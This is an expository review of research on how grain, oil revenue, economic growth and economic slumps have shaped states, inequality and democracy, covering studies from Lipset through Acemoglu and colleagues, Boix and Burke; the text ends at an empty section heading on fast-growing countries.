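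Opie and Atkinson (2025), in *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, reached a similar result by a different method. They placed 868 cultures on a family tree of the world's languages and inferred the order in which each culture acquired its customs. Grain most likely came before states, and grain-growing cultures were more likely to go on to develop taxes. Intensive farming was as likely to follow a state as to precede it. They warn that these conclusions depend on the assumptions behind the tree and that some of the samples are small.

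### What the ruler knew about the harvest

Kings at the top of a chain of chiefs may still have had to consult others, as rulers in many early societies did. In *Origins of Early Democracy*, Ahmed and Stasavage (2020) find that rulers governed jointly with a council in a large fraction of human societies. They argue that councils were more likely where rulers could not easily tell how much people were able to pay in tax.

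Suppose a distant village harvests 100 units in a good year and 60 in a bad one, and the ruler cannot tell which it has been. If he demands 30 every year, people starve or flee in the bad years, but if he demands 10, he gives up revenue in the good ones. The village elders know how large the harvest was, but they have little reason to tell him unless they get some say over the tax, so he gives them seats on a council. Once he has officials who have measured the fields and graded the soil, he can estimate the harvest himself, and the elders lose their bargaining power.

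Ahmed and Stasavage tested this idea by comparing places where the land's suitability for farming varied a lot over short distances, which would make harvests hard for a ruler to guess, with places where it was more uniform. In *The Decline and Rise of Democracy*, Stasavage (2020) treats councils and bureaucrats as alternatives. Bureaucrats could assess land directly, as when Chinese officials mapped individual plots and Aztec scribes used signs for different types of soil. By a common estimate, China's Song emperors collected around a tenth of national output in the eleventh century, when European kings collected 1 or 2 percent. Those kings had few officials and kept having to call assemblies, and in Stasavage's view this administrative backwardness is why Europe's parliaments survived.

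In this argument, it matters whether a parliament or a large tax administration came first. England's Parliament was well established before the Crown had such an administration, so it could insist on controlling it. Where the officials came first, rulers had less reason to create a parliament. Hariri (2012), in *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood*, found that countries outside Europe where states had developed before colonization were less likely to become democracies later. He attributes this to strong local states, which limited how far Europeans could settle, rule and spread their institutions. That explanation does not depend on harvests, so his finding supports Stasavage only indirectly.

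### Inequality in the size of houses

Archaeologists use house sizes to estimate economic inequality among people who left no records of their incomes. *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies* (Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues, 2025) calculates a Gini coefficient of house size for each of 1,173 sites, using 47,019 houses in total. The coefficient is close to 0 when all the houses at a site are about the same size and approaches 1 when a few are enormous and the rest tiny.

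Inequality typically rose more than a thousand years after people began to farm, and Washington State University's *New study reveals wealth inequality's deep roots in human prehistory* (2025) puts the delay at roughly 1,500 years. In small settlements outside larger networks, the inequality coefficient stayed slightly below 0.25 for thousands of years, whether or not people farmed. Nearly all the increase took place in settlements that belonged to a hierarchy of villages and towns, and it was greatest in those at the top.

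Kohler and colleagues link the rise to a shortage of land. While land is plentiful, a family that dislikes its neighbours or its chief can clear a field elsewhere. In Europe, new farming villages kept splitting off to the west and north for about two thousand years, and few places became much larger or richer than the rest in that time. Once the good land was full, people invested in terraces and irrigation, which they could not take with them if they left. House sizes probably understate differences in wealth. The sample is also uneven, since 174 of the 376 European sites are in Britain and most of those date from Roman times.

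Feinman, Quequezana and Green (2025), in *Assessing grand narratives of economic inequality across time*, argue that farming and large populations do not lead inevitably to inequality, because farming societies differed so much. For example, the people of the Indus civilization, in what is now Pakistan and north-west India, grew wheat and barley and built large towns about 4,500 years ago, yet archaeologists have found no clear palace or royal tomb there. Grain allowed rulers to live off farmers, but it did not determine how much they took or how they governed.

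How early governments raised money seems to have mattered more for how autocratic they were than how many people they ruled. *The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) scored 40 cases from 31 early societies on how autocratic they were, mostly from the remains of buildings. Council halls and open squares counted as signs of shared power, and a palace five times the size of an ordinary house counted as a sign of autocracy. Feinman told Scientific American that population explained only about a quarter of the variation. Autocracy was most strongly linked to outside revenue. Independent Media Institute's *Scale raises the ceiling but fiscal foundations determine whether autocracy or democracy* (2026) gives mines, long-distance trade, forced labour and war as examples, in contrast to broad taxes on the population. The researchers scored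 societies they had studied themselves, and 40 cases cannot show whether outside revenue made rulers autocratic or autocratic rulers sought it out.

### How oil pays for a government

Oil is the clearest modern example of such revenue. A government that needs $20 billion a year could collect $4,000 from each of five million households, any of which might hide its income, protest or vote for somebody else, or it could sell 250 million barrels of oil at $80 each from a small number of fields. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a state that lives on income like this and needs little tax from its people.

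According to *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022), oil gives the government a large income that is not tax. The ruler uses it to keep taxes low and public spending high, which gives people less reason to demand a say, and to pay the armed forces generously, so that they stay loyal and suppress anyone who protests anyway. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. He also found that it increases some kinds of corruption and, in poorer countries under certain conditions, is associated with civil war.

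### The dispute over the resource curse

The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this conclusion in 2011. Most earlier studies had compared oil producers with other countries, which may differ in many other ways. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data from as far back as 1800. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found eight where democracy seemed to decline as resource income rose, 19 where the two rose together, and 26 with no clear pattern. They concluded that there was no resource curse.

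Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found that Haber and Menaldo were right about the years before the 1970s. Until 1918 no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person a year, in 2007 prices, and only four did in 1949. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until governments nationalized the industry, mainly in the 1970s. By one estimate, the governments' share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. From 1940 to 1980 oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980 the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and at five times the rate of producers with at least $500 of oil per person.

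Andersen and Ross also objected that Haber and Menaldo had no comparison group when they followed countries one at a time. The oil states did become somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but the rest of the world changed much more. The objection is strong because a country could become more democratic over time even while oil was holding it back.

The size of the effect is less certain. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score over five years by about one point out of 100 if the change is dated to 1980, and by 4.7 points if it is dated to 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they include democracies, which oil does not seem to harm on average. They also say they cannot prove that nationalization caused the change.

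Andersen, Hamang and Ross then studied 36 countries whose oil production had fallen for at least ten years after peaking, and compared changes in democracy before and after the peak.

| Countries | Change in democracy score 15 years after the peak, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| All 36 | +9 |
| 14 that peaked before 1980 | +8 (could be chance) |
| 22 that peaked after 1980 | +13 |
| 6 of those 22, with the most oil per person | +20 |

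Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 countries were more democratic. Democracy was spreading elsewhere too, so that count alone has the same weakness as Haber and Menaldo's, but the table shows that the producers gained relative to the general trend. Government revenue also fell by about ten percentage points of GDP within ten years, and protests for democracy increased. That is what the rentier theory predicts, although a few of the countries may have been changing for other reasons.

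Some researchers doubt that there is a general oil curse. Smith and Waldner (2021) attribute it to particular events in the Middle East and North Africa, which other scholars mistook for a worldwide pattern. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), in *New evidence on the oil-democracy nexus utilising the Varieties of Democracy data*, found that, in 100 developing countries, the curse appears or disappears depending on which other factors the analysis controls for. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, see less agreement among scholars than there was a decade earlier. There is fairly good evidence that oil has helped dictators survive since about 1980, but only weak evidence that it turns democracies into dictatorships.

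### Norway and Kuwait

When oil companies found a large field off Norway in 1969, the country already had a parliament that could dismiss governments, votes for all adults and an experienced civil service. The Norwegian state took most of the profits, as the Gulf states did, but parliament decided how to use them. From the 1990s most of the money went into a public investment fund, now worth about $2 trillion, and governments normally spend only the fund's expected return. Norwegians still pay income tax and a sales tax of 25%.

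Kuwait's ruling family, the Al Sabah, once depended on merchants who dealt in pearls and paid customs duties. When the ruler raised taxes in about 1910, some of the richest pearl merchants moved to Bahrain, and he had to ask them to return. In 1938 leading families elected a council to share power with his grandson, Ahmad al-Jaber, who by then ruled Kuwait. Ahmad dissolved it within six months, after disputes over, among other things, control of the oil company's payments. After oil exports began in 1946, the merchants received state contracts and generous prices for their land. Kuwaitis pay no income tax, and most who work have government jobs.

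Some of the merchants' earlier influence survived. Kuwait has had an elected assembly since 1963, with more power than any other in the Gulf, but emirs suspended it in 1976, 1986 and 2024. Saudi Arabia, which had no such merchant council to build on, scored 0.013 out of 1 for democracy in the late 1970s, the lowest of all 36 countries in the study of oil peaks.

Comparing Norway and Kuwait cannot show how much earlier institutions matter, because they are only two countries and Norway was also far richer when it found oil. Swenson and Schmoll found in *Ballots over Barrels* that new oil has not transformed politics in Guyana, another country that was already a democracy. They trace the threats to its democracy to ethnic division and winner-take-all elections. Venezuela had been a democracy for forty years when Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and he used oil money to build a loyal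 following while weakening the courts and the legislature.

Oil may even affect which countries exist. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces Brunei's authoritarian government to oil exploration under British rule and attributes its separate statehood partly to oil. The sultan kept Brunei out of Malaysia in 1963. Without oil, he might have been one of several sultans in a larger country with elections, a possibility that comparisons between existing countries leave out.

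### Farmers and oil workers

Rulers could take grain and oil with little bargaining because they could find, guard, and sell or use both without local people's agreement. But a king whose revenue came from grain still needed most of the population to farm. If he took too much, people starved or ran away and the next harvest was smaller. By contrast, Saudi Arabia's state oil company employs about 75,000 people in a country of some 35 million, so the government's main income depends on the work of very few people. Oil workers can still strike, as Iran's did in 1978, but they are easier to supervise or replace than coal miners were.

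A ruler who relies on oil revenue may need his people's support again if he loses control of the oil. Iraq occupied Kuwait in August 1990, and the emir fled to Saudi Arabia. He still had Kuwait's foreign investments, but he needed to show other governments that Kuwaitis wanted him back. That October, he met opposition leaders and merchants in Jeddah. They gave him their support, and his government promised to restore the assembly. Kuwaitis elected a new assembly in 1992.

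## Do richer countries become democracies?

Most rich countries are democracies, though some oil states, such as Kuwait, are not. In 1999, 94% of countries with an income above $10,000 a head held free and competitive elections, compared with 18% of those below $2,000 (Boix 2011, *Democracy, Development, and the International System*). According to the modernization hypothesis, this is because economic development causes countries to become, or to stay, democracies. If the hypothesis is right, growth should eventually disperse power whether or not rulers want it to. Researchers agree that wealth and democracy are correlated but have argued since the 1950s about why.

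### Lipset's argument

The sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset set out the best-known version of the hypothesis in 1959, in *Some Social Requisites of Democracy*. He defined democracy as a system that gives people regular constitutional opportunities to change who governs them. He split each of two groups of countries into a more democratic half and a less democratic half, and compared the halves' averages.

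| | Income per head | People per motor vehicle | Employed men who worked in farming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe and English-speaking countries, more democratic | $695 | 17 | 21% |
| Europe and English-speaking countries, less democratic | $308 | 143 | 41% |
| Latin America, more democratic | $171 | 99 | 52% |
| Latin America, less democratic | $119 | 274 | 67% |

Lipset thought that education explained much of the link between wealth and democracy. Surveys in several countries had found that people with more schooling were more tolerant of opponents and more likely to prefer several parties to one, and that schooling mattered far more than income or occupation.

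Development also made class conflict milder. Workers with steady jobs and some savings can wait for gradual reform, while those with nothing to lose may support a revolutionary party. As more people reached middle incomes, the middle class outgrew the poor and could reward moderate parties and punish extreme ones. In very poor countries, the upper class tended to see the poor as naturally inferior and their claim to political rights as absurd. In richer countries, the upper class could afford some redistribution, so it had less to fear from losing an election. Lipset added that better-off people join more clubs, unions and other associations, which can resist the state and train their members in politics.

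Lipset's own figures show that income was not decisive. The less democratic half of Europe was richer than the more democratic half of Latin America, although he set a lower standard of democracy for Latin America. He also acknowledged that Germany was industrial and well educated when it became a dictatorship, and attributed the dictatorship to historical events that had kept democracy from winning the loyalty of important groups. A larger problem is that his averages describe countries at about the same date, so they do not show whether wealth or democracy came first. Lipset wrote that richer nations were more likely to "sustain democracy", which leaves open whether wealth creates democracies or only preserves them.

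### Creating democracies or keeping them

Rich countries could end up democratic even if wealth never helped to create a single democracy. Suppose that every dictatorship, rich or poor, has a 2% chance each year of becoming a democracy. Suppose also that democracies have a 12% chance each year of collapsing in poor countries, and never collapse in rich ones. In the long run, the share of countries that are democracies is

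p / (p + q)

where p is the yearly chance that a dictatorship becomes a democracy and q is the yearly chance that a democracy collapses. In poor countries the share is 2 / (2 + 12), or 14%. In rich countries it is 100%.

Przeworski and Limongi (1997) argued in *Modernization* that the real world works roughly this way. They followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990, leaving out six that earned at least half their income from oil. They counted a country as a democracy if voters chose both the government and the legislature in elections that the opposition had some chance of winning. They measured income in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries, and $1,000 then bought about as much as $3,000 does now.

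| Income per head | Democracies that collapsed, % a year | Dictatorships that became democracies, % a year | Years of dictatorship observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 12.5 | 0.7 | 915 |
| $1,001–2,000 | 5.7 | 2.5 | 727 |
| $2,001–3,000 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 290 |
| $3,001–4,000 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 186 |
| $4,001–5,000 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 122 |
| $5,001–6,000 | 0.9 | 6.4 | 78 |
| $6,001–7,000 | 0.8 | 6.3 | 32 |
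| Over $7,000 | 0 | 3.3 | 30 |

At these rates, a democracy in the poorest group would last eight years on average. The richest democracy to collapse was Argentina, which had an income of $6,055 per person in 1975, the year before its army seized power. Thirty-two democracies spent a combined 736 years above that level, and none collapsed.

The threshold has held up less well since. Thailand's army overthrew an elected government in 2006, when the country was about as rich as Argentina had been, and another in 2014. In 2020 the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that scores political systems, stopped classifying Hungary, a much richer country, as a democracy. Rich democracies still rarely collapse.

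Przeworski and Limongi suggest that wealth protects democracy because extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Parties that accept elections each get some share of national income, while a party that fights for a dictatorship might get all of it or lose everything. That gamble may seem worthwhile in a poor country, but fewer people want to take it in a rich one, where the losers of an election still live well.

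They found much less evidence that wealth brings dictatorships down. Only 19 of the 123 dictatorships grew for a long period and reached $4,115, the income at which a country was as likely to be a democracy as not. Some lasted for decades afterwards. Spain passed that level in 1964, but Franco ruled until he died in 1975. Singapore reached $11,698 in 1990 without becoming a democracy by their definition. By a rough conversion, China's income is now at least twice $4,115, and a single party still governs.

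A dictatorship may also fall after years of growth for unrelated reasons. Przeworski and Limongi suppose that Taiwan's dictatorship had a 2% chance of ending each year, whatever happened to the economy. It would then have had about an even chance of ending between 1961 and 1995, so the fact that it fell after rapid growth does not show that growth caused its fall.

They concluded that there are "no grounds to believe that economic development breeds democracies". That claim is stronger than their own figures support. Dictatorships with incomes between $4,000 and $7,000 became democracies seven to ten times as often as those below $1,000. The rate drops above $7,000, but that figure depends on one transition in 30 years of observation.

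### Starting the clock before 1950

Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, objected that Przeworski and Limongi's data, which begin in 1950, miss most of the countries that grew rich and then became democracies. By 1950, 17 of the 20 countries with incomes above $4,000 were already democracies. The rich dictatorships left in the data are the ones that had resisted whatever changed the others. There are also very few of them. If only one dictatorship remained, with an income of $10,000, the estimated chance of a transition at that income would be either 100% or zero, depending on what happened in that country.

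Boix and Stokes extended the data back to 1850, counting a country as a democracy if it had free elections, a government answerable to voters or parliament, and votes for at least half of all men. Before 1925, a dictatorship or narrow oligarchy with an income of $1,000 per person had less than a 5% chance of becoming a democracy in a given year. At $3,500, the chance was more than 20%. After 1945, income had a much weaker effect on transitions to democracy but a stronger effect on whether democracies survived.

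They also question the explanation for why wealth protects democracy. If people in a rich country have less reason to fight over who rules, a dictator's supporters there should have less to fear from elections, so wealth should help create democracies as well as preserve them. Epstein et al., in *Democratic Transitions*, also found that higher income makes transitions more likely when researchers treat partial democracies as a separate group.

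The nineteenth-century evidence is limited because it covers few countries and relies on incomes that economists reconstructed long afterwards. By Przeworski and Limongi's rough estimates, Norway became a democracy in 1884 with an income per person of $1,228, Britain in 1911 with $3,016 and Germany in 1919 with $1,072. Britain's neighbours did not have to become as rich as Britain first, perhaps because they could copy its institutions or feared the same unrest.

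### Comparing each country with itself

All these comparisons could mislead if some lasting feature of a country, such as how Europeans colonized it, made it both rich and democratic. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues tried to remove the influence of such features by giving each country its own constant in the analysis, called a country fixed effect, which absorbs whatever is always true of that country. They also gave each year a constant, which absorbs changes that affect all countries equally.

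Suppose that researchers score democracy from 0 to 1 in two countries:

| | Income in 1970 | Income in 2000 | Democracy in 1970 | Democracy in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $10,000 | $20,000 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Country B | $2,000 | $2,000 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Country A's income doubled between the two years and country B's did not change, yet both countries' democracy scores rose by 0.1, so growth made no visible difference. A simple comparison would still suggest that income produces democracy, because country A is richer and scores 0.5 higher in both years. The constant for each country absorbs that lasting gap, and the constant for each year absorbs the shared rise of 0.1, which leaves nothing for income to explain.

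For each country and each five-year period, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated

democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × log of income five years ago + country constant + year constant

where γ is the effect of income. (The logarithm means that doubling income has the same effect at any starting level.) Because a country's score depends partly on its previous score, an increase builds on itself, and the long-run effect is γ / (1 − α).

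"Income and Democracy" (2008) uses data on 150 countries from 1960 to 2000. Without a separate constant for each country, the coefficient on income (γ) was 0.072, which implies that doubling a country's income raises its democracy score by 0.05 within five years and by 0.17 in the long run. With those constants, γ fell to 0.010, and doubling income raised the score by only about 0.01 in the long run.

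The estimate does not rule out an effect, since its margin of error runs from about −0.06 to 0.08, which just includes the original 0.072. But other methods gave estimates below zero, and there was no clear effect over ten- and twenty-year intervals or in a comparison of changes in income and democracy in 37 countries between 1900 and 2000. The researchers also used past savings rates and the growth of each country's trading partners to isolate changes in income that democracy could not have caused. They found no effect with either method, although they accept that both could go wrong.

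In the follow-up *Reevaluating the Modernization Hypothesis* (2007), the same researchers questioned even the finding that income protects existing democracies. After accounting for lasting differences between countries, they found no evidence that income affected transitions to or from democracy.

Over 500 years, however, the countries that grew most became more democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that countries took different paths at a few critical moments, such as colonization, and that some of these led to both wealth and democracy. Among former colonies, the link disappears when they take account of each place's population density in 1500, its date of independence and how tightly its early institutions limited rulers. They say other explanations could fit the pattern, including an effect of income that takes centuries to appear.

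### Why the effect might be hidden

The most direct criticism comes from *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)*, which argues that the 2008 method was bound to produce insignificant results and that a small change in it reveals a strong effect of income. Much of the difficulty is that country constants remove every stable difference between countries, including any that income produced before 1960. Sweden was already rich and fully democratic by then, so its later growth could not raise its democracy score.

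A result of zero can also be an average of opposite effects. Cervellati, Jung and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (2012) and found that income had a different effect in former colonies than elsewhere. In the version published in 2014, the effect was negative in former colonies and positive in other countries. Przeworski and Limongi had noticed something similar: in countries already independent in 1950, an extra $1,000 a head raised a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a democracy by about one percentage point, while in newer countries it lowered the chance by about two.

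Boix studied a longer period, 1820 to 2000, and kept the constants for each country and year. He reports that doubling income raises a country's democracy score by about 0.2 in the long run. Since his model also uses the logarithm of income, the figure should be nearer 0.14, which is still more than ten times the effect Acemoglu and colleagues found. He thinks their test of the twentieth century missed the effect because it included only about 25 countries, observed every 25 years.

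The effect of income on democracy varied widely over Boix's period. Income made no difference before 1848, a substantial difference from 1850 to 1920, almost none between the world wars and at the height of the Cold War, and the largest difference from the late 1970s. Boix attributes these changes to the great powers. After 1815 the Russian, Austrian and Prussian monarchies, known as the Holy Alliance, sent or threatened to send troops against liberal revolts. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union blocked democracy in Eastern Europe, and the United States often preferred a friendly dictator to the risk of a revolution in a poor country. The United States was more willing to support elections in countries that had grown richer, such as South Korea in 1987.

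To test this, Boix grouped years by which kinds of great power were dominant and whether they formed alliances along ideological lines. When the great powers were democracies, as in the 1920s and 1990s, income had about twice as much effect on democracy as during the Cold War. It had no effect under the Holy Alliance. Of the countries with incomes above $3,000 in 1996 dollars, three quarters were democracies between the world wars, fewer than half during the Cold War and about 60% soon after the Soviet Union collapsed. His categories are broad, and he chose them knowing when democracy had spread, which partly explains why they fit the data so closely.

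The effect could also arrive late. Treisman (2015), in *Income, Democracy, and Leader Turnover*, found that higher income leads to more democracy mostly after 10 to 20 years, because a breakthrough usually comes only after the dictator leaves office. In the short run, fast growth helps the dictator stay. Treisman argues that reformers either introduce democracy or lose power fairly quickly, so dictators who last a long time are rarely reformers. A dictator who wants growth to prolong his rule may therefore prepare the country for democracy after him. Spain fits this account well. Its economy grew quickly in the 1960s, Franco died in 1975, and Spaniards elected a parliament in 1977. But Franco's death did not make democracy inevitable. In Syria and North Korea, dictators passed power to their sons.

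### Does democracy make countries richer?

Some of the correlation probably exists because democracy raises incomes. In 2019 Acemoglu, Robinson, Naidu and the economist Pascual Restrepo estimated that 25 years after becoming a democracy, a country has an income per head about 20% higher than it would otherwise have had. They used data on 175 countries from 1960 to 2010.

Their main difficulty was that income usually falls shortly before a dictatorship ends. A country that loses 10% of its income in a crisis and then recovers will seem to prosper under its new democracy, even if it would have recovered anyway. They therefore compared new democracies with dictatorships whose incomes had recently followed a similar path. They also used democratization in neighbouring countries as an instrument, because democracy tends to spread within regions for reasons that may have little to do with any one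 country's economy. The results would be misleading if the neighbours' democratization also affected a country's growth directly, beyond the regional economic trends they allowed for.

A gain of 20% explains only a small part of the income gap between democracies and dictatorships. Acemoglu and colleagues' figures for the 1990s imply that the most democratic countries were about seven times as rich as the least democratic. Most of that difference must come from wealth helping democracy, older causes of both, or coincidence.

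The fall in income before a transition may also make the effect of wealth harder to see. If a crisis brings down a fairly rich dictatorship, the country's income falls just as its democracy score rises. When the country is compared with itself over five or ten years, lower income then goes with more democracy, even if decades of growth had made the transition possible.

Boix tested the order of events and found a different result. Past income helped to predict later democracy. Past limits on the ruler's power helped to predict later income, but past democracy did not. His test covered a longer period but was simpler, and it did not compare new democracies with dictatorships in similar economic trouble. The evidence that democracy raises income is therefore good but not settled, and the 20% estimate is an average, so it is a poor guide to any one country.

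### One world history

These studies have thousands of observations but far fewer independent events. Poland, Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Bulgaria and East Germany all began to abandon communist rule in 1989, after the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev made clear that his troops would not keep their governments in power. They appear in the data as five transitions in countries with different incomes, but one decision in Moscow made all of them possible. The constants for each year do not fully correct for this, because they remove only changes that affect every country equally, and the Soviet collapse mattered far more in Poland than in Peru.

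Year constants can also remove some of income's real effect. If worldwide growth had made democracy more acceptable everywhere, through trade, travel or example, the year constants would absorb that change and the estimated effect of income would leave it out. Acemoglu and colleagues think this is unlikely, because countries that grew faster than others did not become more democratic than others. That is a reasonable inference, but it cannot rule out an effect that every country shared.

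Wars changed the number of democracies more abruptly than growth did. By Boix's count, 28 countries, or 42% of all independent states, had competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War. By 1940 only 13 did. Germany had just conquered Norway, Denmark, Belgium, the Netherlands and France, all democracies and among the richer countries in the world.

Britain and the United States, which had industrialized early and already had elected governments, won both world wars, and the United States outlasted the Soviet Union. After 1945 the Western allies oversaw the return of elections in Japan and West Germany, while the Soviet Union put communists in power across Eastern Europe. The link between wealth and democracy that Lipset measured in the 1950s was partly a result of where each side's armies had been in 1945.

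The Allied victories were partly due to industry, since American factories supplied much of the war effort. Growth may therefore have spread democracy by arming countries that were already democratic, without making dictatorships any more likely to reform themselves. But industry also armed the Soviet Union, which did most of the fighting against the German army on land and used its victory to spread dictatorship.

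Statistical controls cannot show what would have happened if other countries had industrialized first or won the wars. In Przeworski and Limongi's data, East Germany's income per person in 1988 was $10,433, more than twice Portugal's when its dictatorship fell in 1974, although many economists think that East German figures were inflated. If Soviet troops had kept East Germany's government in power, the country might still be a standard example of a rich dictatorship that growth had not changed.

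## Does fast growth weaken or protect the government in power?

In 1989 crowds demanded political change in both East Germany and China. East Germany was fairly rich but growing slowly, while China was poor and had grown by almost 10% a year for a decade. East Germany's communist government lost power within months, but China's government sent the army against the protesters and still rules. These two cases suggest, but cannot prove, that the speed of growth may affect a government's survival differently than a country's wealth does.

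### Olson, Huntington and Friedman

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force* (1963) that rapid economic change destabilizes politics whether incomes are rising or falling, because it changes people's place in society. He disagreed with the many American officials who, in the early 1960s, expected foreign aid to make poor countries peaceful by making them grow (The American Interest, 2006).

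Olson thought fast growth could threaten a government by making some people richer and others poorer. Suppose ten families each earn 100, and after a few years of industrial growth three earn 200 and seven earn 80. Average income has risen by 16%, but most families are poorer. The newly poor resent what they have lost, and the newly rich want influence to match their money. Growth also draws people away from the villages and families that used to support and restrain them.

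Olson pointed to the growth that preceded the French Revolution and the revolutions in Russia, but accepted that such examples could not prove his case because other causes also contributed. Russia had industrialized quickly from the 1890s, but its revolutions of 1905 and 1917 both came during disastrous wars.

The political scientist Samuel Huntington made a related argument in *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968) to explain the coups and uprisings of the 1950s and 1960s in Asia, Africa and Latin America. He argued that schools, cities and newspapers were bringing new groups into politics faster than those countries could build parties, legislatures and civil services to deal with their demands. In his view, traditional and fully modern societies both tend to be stable, and the transition from one to the other is dangerous. He thought a government with a strong party could survive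 the transition, so he rated communist states highly. Chinese writers who wanted economic reform under a strong state took up his book after a translation appeared in 1988.

The economist Benjamin Friedman is more hopeful. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), and again in *Capitalism, Economic Growth & Democracy* (2007), he argues that people judge how well off they are by comparing themselves with their own past and with their neighbours. When their lives are improving, they care less about staying ahead of others, so they are more willing to accept immigrants, help the poor and share political rights. The gains have to reach most people, so his argument would not apply to growth that benefits only Olson's ten families.

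Friedman's evidence is mostly a list of reforms and reversals. The United States severely restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and removed the discriminatory quotas in 1965, during a long boom. The Nazis won only 2.8% of the vote in 1928, before the Depression. Friedman acknowledges several exceptions, above all the 1930s in the United States, when the Depression strengthened democracy. His essay omits others. For example, Southern states kept adopting laws to exclude Black voters until 1908, although the American economy had been recovering since the late 1890s.

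Other scholars predict more simply that growth helps whoever is in power. A ruler in a growing economy looks competent and has more money to reward supporters. Opponents find it harder to organize mass protests, because people with work lose more by taking a day off to join them. A slump reverses these effects and may give people a chance to change the political system.

### Do rulers last longer in good years?

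It is hard to tell whether slow growth brings rulers down, because a government that is about to fall frightens investors, which may cause the slowdown. In *Economic Growth and Political Survival*, Burke (2011) dealt with this by looking at changes in growth caused by factors outside a country's politics: the world prices of its exports, growth in the countries that bought them, rainfall and temperature. He used data on 160 countries from 1963 to 2001 and left out rulers who died naturally or were removed by foreign states.

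One extra percentage point of growth in income per head reduced a leader's chance of losing office the following year by 1.1 percentage points. The effect was about the same in autocracies, at 1.2 points. Growth reduced the chance of both lawful departures, such as election defeats, and unlawful ones, such as coups.

Autocrats in these data lost office about once in ten years. Burke's estimate implies that a ruler with a 10% chance of losing power each year when the economy grows by 2% would have about a 4% chance if it grew by 7%. His chance of lasting ten years would rise from 35% to about 66%. These figures are only an illustration, because Burke measured the effect of good and bad years, and people may come to take growth for granted if it stays fast for decades. The estimate for autocracies is also imprecise.

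Burke also found that governments jailed or killed fewer opponents in years of faster growth. The data came mainly from New York Times reports, which probably missed many of these purges.

### Droughts and democracy

If growth protects rulers, a slump should give their opponents an opening. Burke and Leigh (2010), in *Do Output Contractions Trigger Democratic Change?*, illustrate why with a model of a citizen who decides whether to protest. He protests if

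p × benefit > (1 − p) × cost

where p is the chance that protest wins new rights. Suppose that he puts this chance at 10%, values the rights at 50 days' pay, and expects a failed protest to cost him eight days' pay. Protesting is worth 5 days' pay to him and costs 7.2 on average, so he stays at home. If a slump leaves him without work and halves the cost, the average falls to 3.6 and he joins in. The rights are worth the same as before, but he has less to lose.

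Brückner and Ciccone (2011), in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity*, tested whether falls in income led to democracy in sub-Saharan Africa between 1980 and 2004. Many Africans depended on rain-fed farming, and a government cannot cause a drought, so they used rainfall as an instrument to estimate the effect of income on democracy. A 10% fall in rainfall reduced income per head by about 0.8% and raised the country's democracy score by about 0.7 points out of 100 the following year. A temporary 1% fall in income raised the chance that an autocracy became a democracy by 1.3 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 3.6% a year. Madagascar and Mali, for example, held free elections in the early 1990s after droughts.

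The result fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites share power when the threat of revolt is temporary. But rain might also affect politics in ways that don't involve income. Floods can block roads and keep protesters apart, while drought sends young men from villages into cities, where they can organize more easily. Brückner and Ciccone found no clear effect of rain on either income or democracy in countries with less farming, which suggests that rain mattered mainly through the harvest. A bigger problem is that the result depends on comparing each year's rain with the country's usual level. When they compared it with the previous year's rain instead, the effect changed sign depending on how they measured democracy. They argue that the usual level is the right comparison because people protest when times are worse than they expect later times to be.

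Ciccone (2018), in *Democratic Tipping Points*, studied the 32 countries most dependent on farming over about fifty years. A typical drop in rainfall cut crop output by around 1% for a single year, but autocracies that had experienced one were still about 2.5 percentage points more likely to be democratic ten years later. That effect seems very large for a loss of perhaps 0.4% of national income. Either farmers' distress matters far more than the fall in national income, or the drop in rainfall also affected politics in other ways.

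Burke and Leigh found a similar pattern among 154 countries from 1963 to 2007. According to Good Authority's *Drought and Democratization* (2010), their main result means that a one-year recession that cut growth by six percentage points raised an autocracy's chance of major democratic reform the next year by eight points. The article adds that slumps may determine when a regime changes but not whether the country eventually becomes democratic.

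The political effect of a slump seems to depend on its cause. In the appendix to their article, Burke and Leigh found that bad weather made democratic reform more likely but falls in export prices had almost no effect, although their test of prices was weak. Burke found the reverse for individual leaders, who lost office after export slumps but not clearly after bad weather. One possible explanation is that an export slump hurts generals, officials and businessmen, who can replace the ruler and keep the system, while a failed harvest hurts people who lack that option.

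Treisman finds that slumps bring political reform in richer autocracies only if the ruler falls. He lists 21 dictators under whom income per head rose above $6,000 in 1990 prices. In 16 of their countries, politics became freer in the decade after the dictator left, and the average gain was 8.1 points on a 21-point scale, compared with 1.1 for autocracies in general. But the list includes Hitler, whom foreign armies defeated, and the communist rulers of Hungary, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, who left office while Soviet control of Eastern Europe was breaking down. These four rulers' countries had four of the seven largest gains. In a later review, Treisman lists military defeat, along with economic crisis and the departure of leaders, among the events that turn wealth into democracy.

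### Five countries that grew fast

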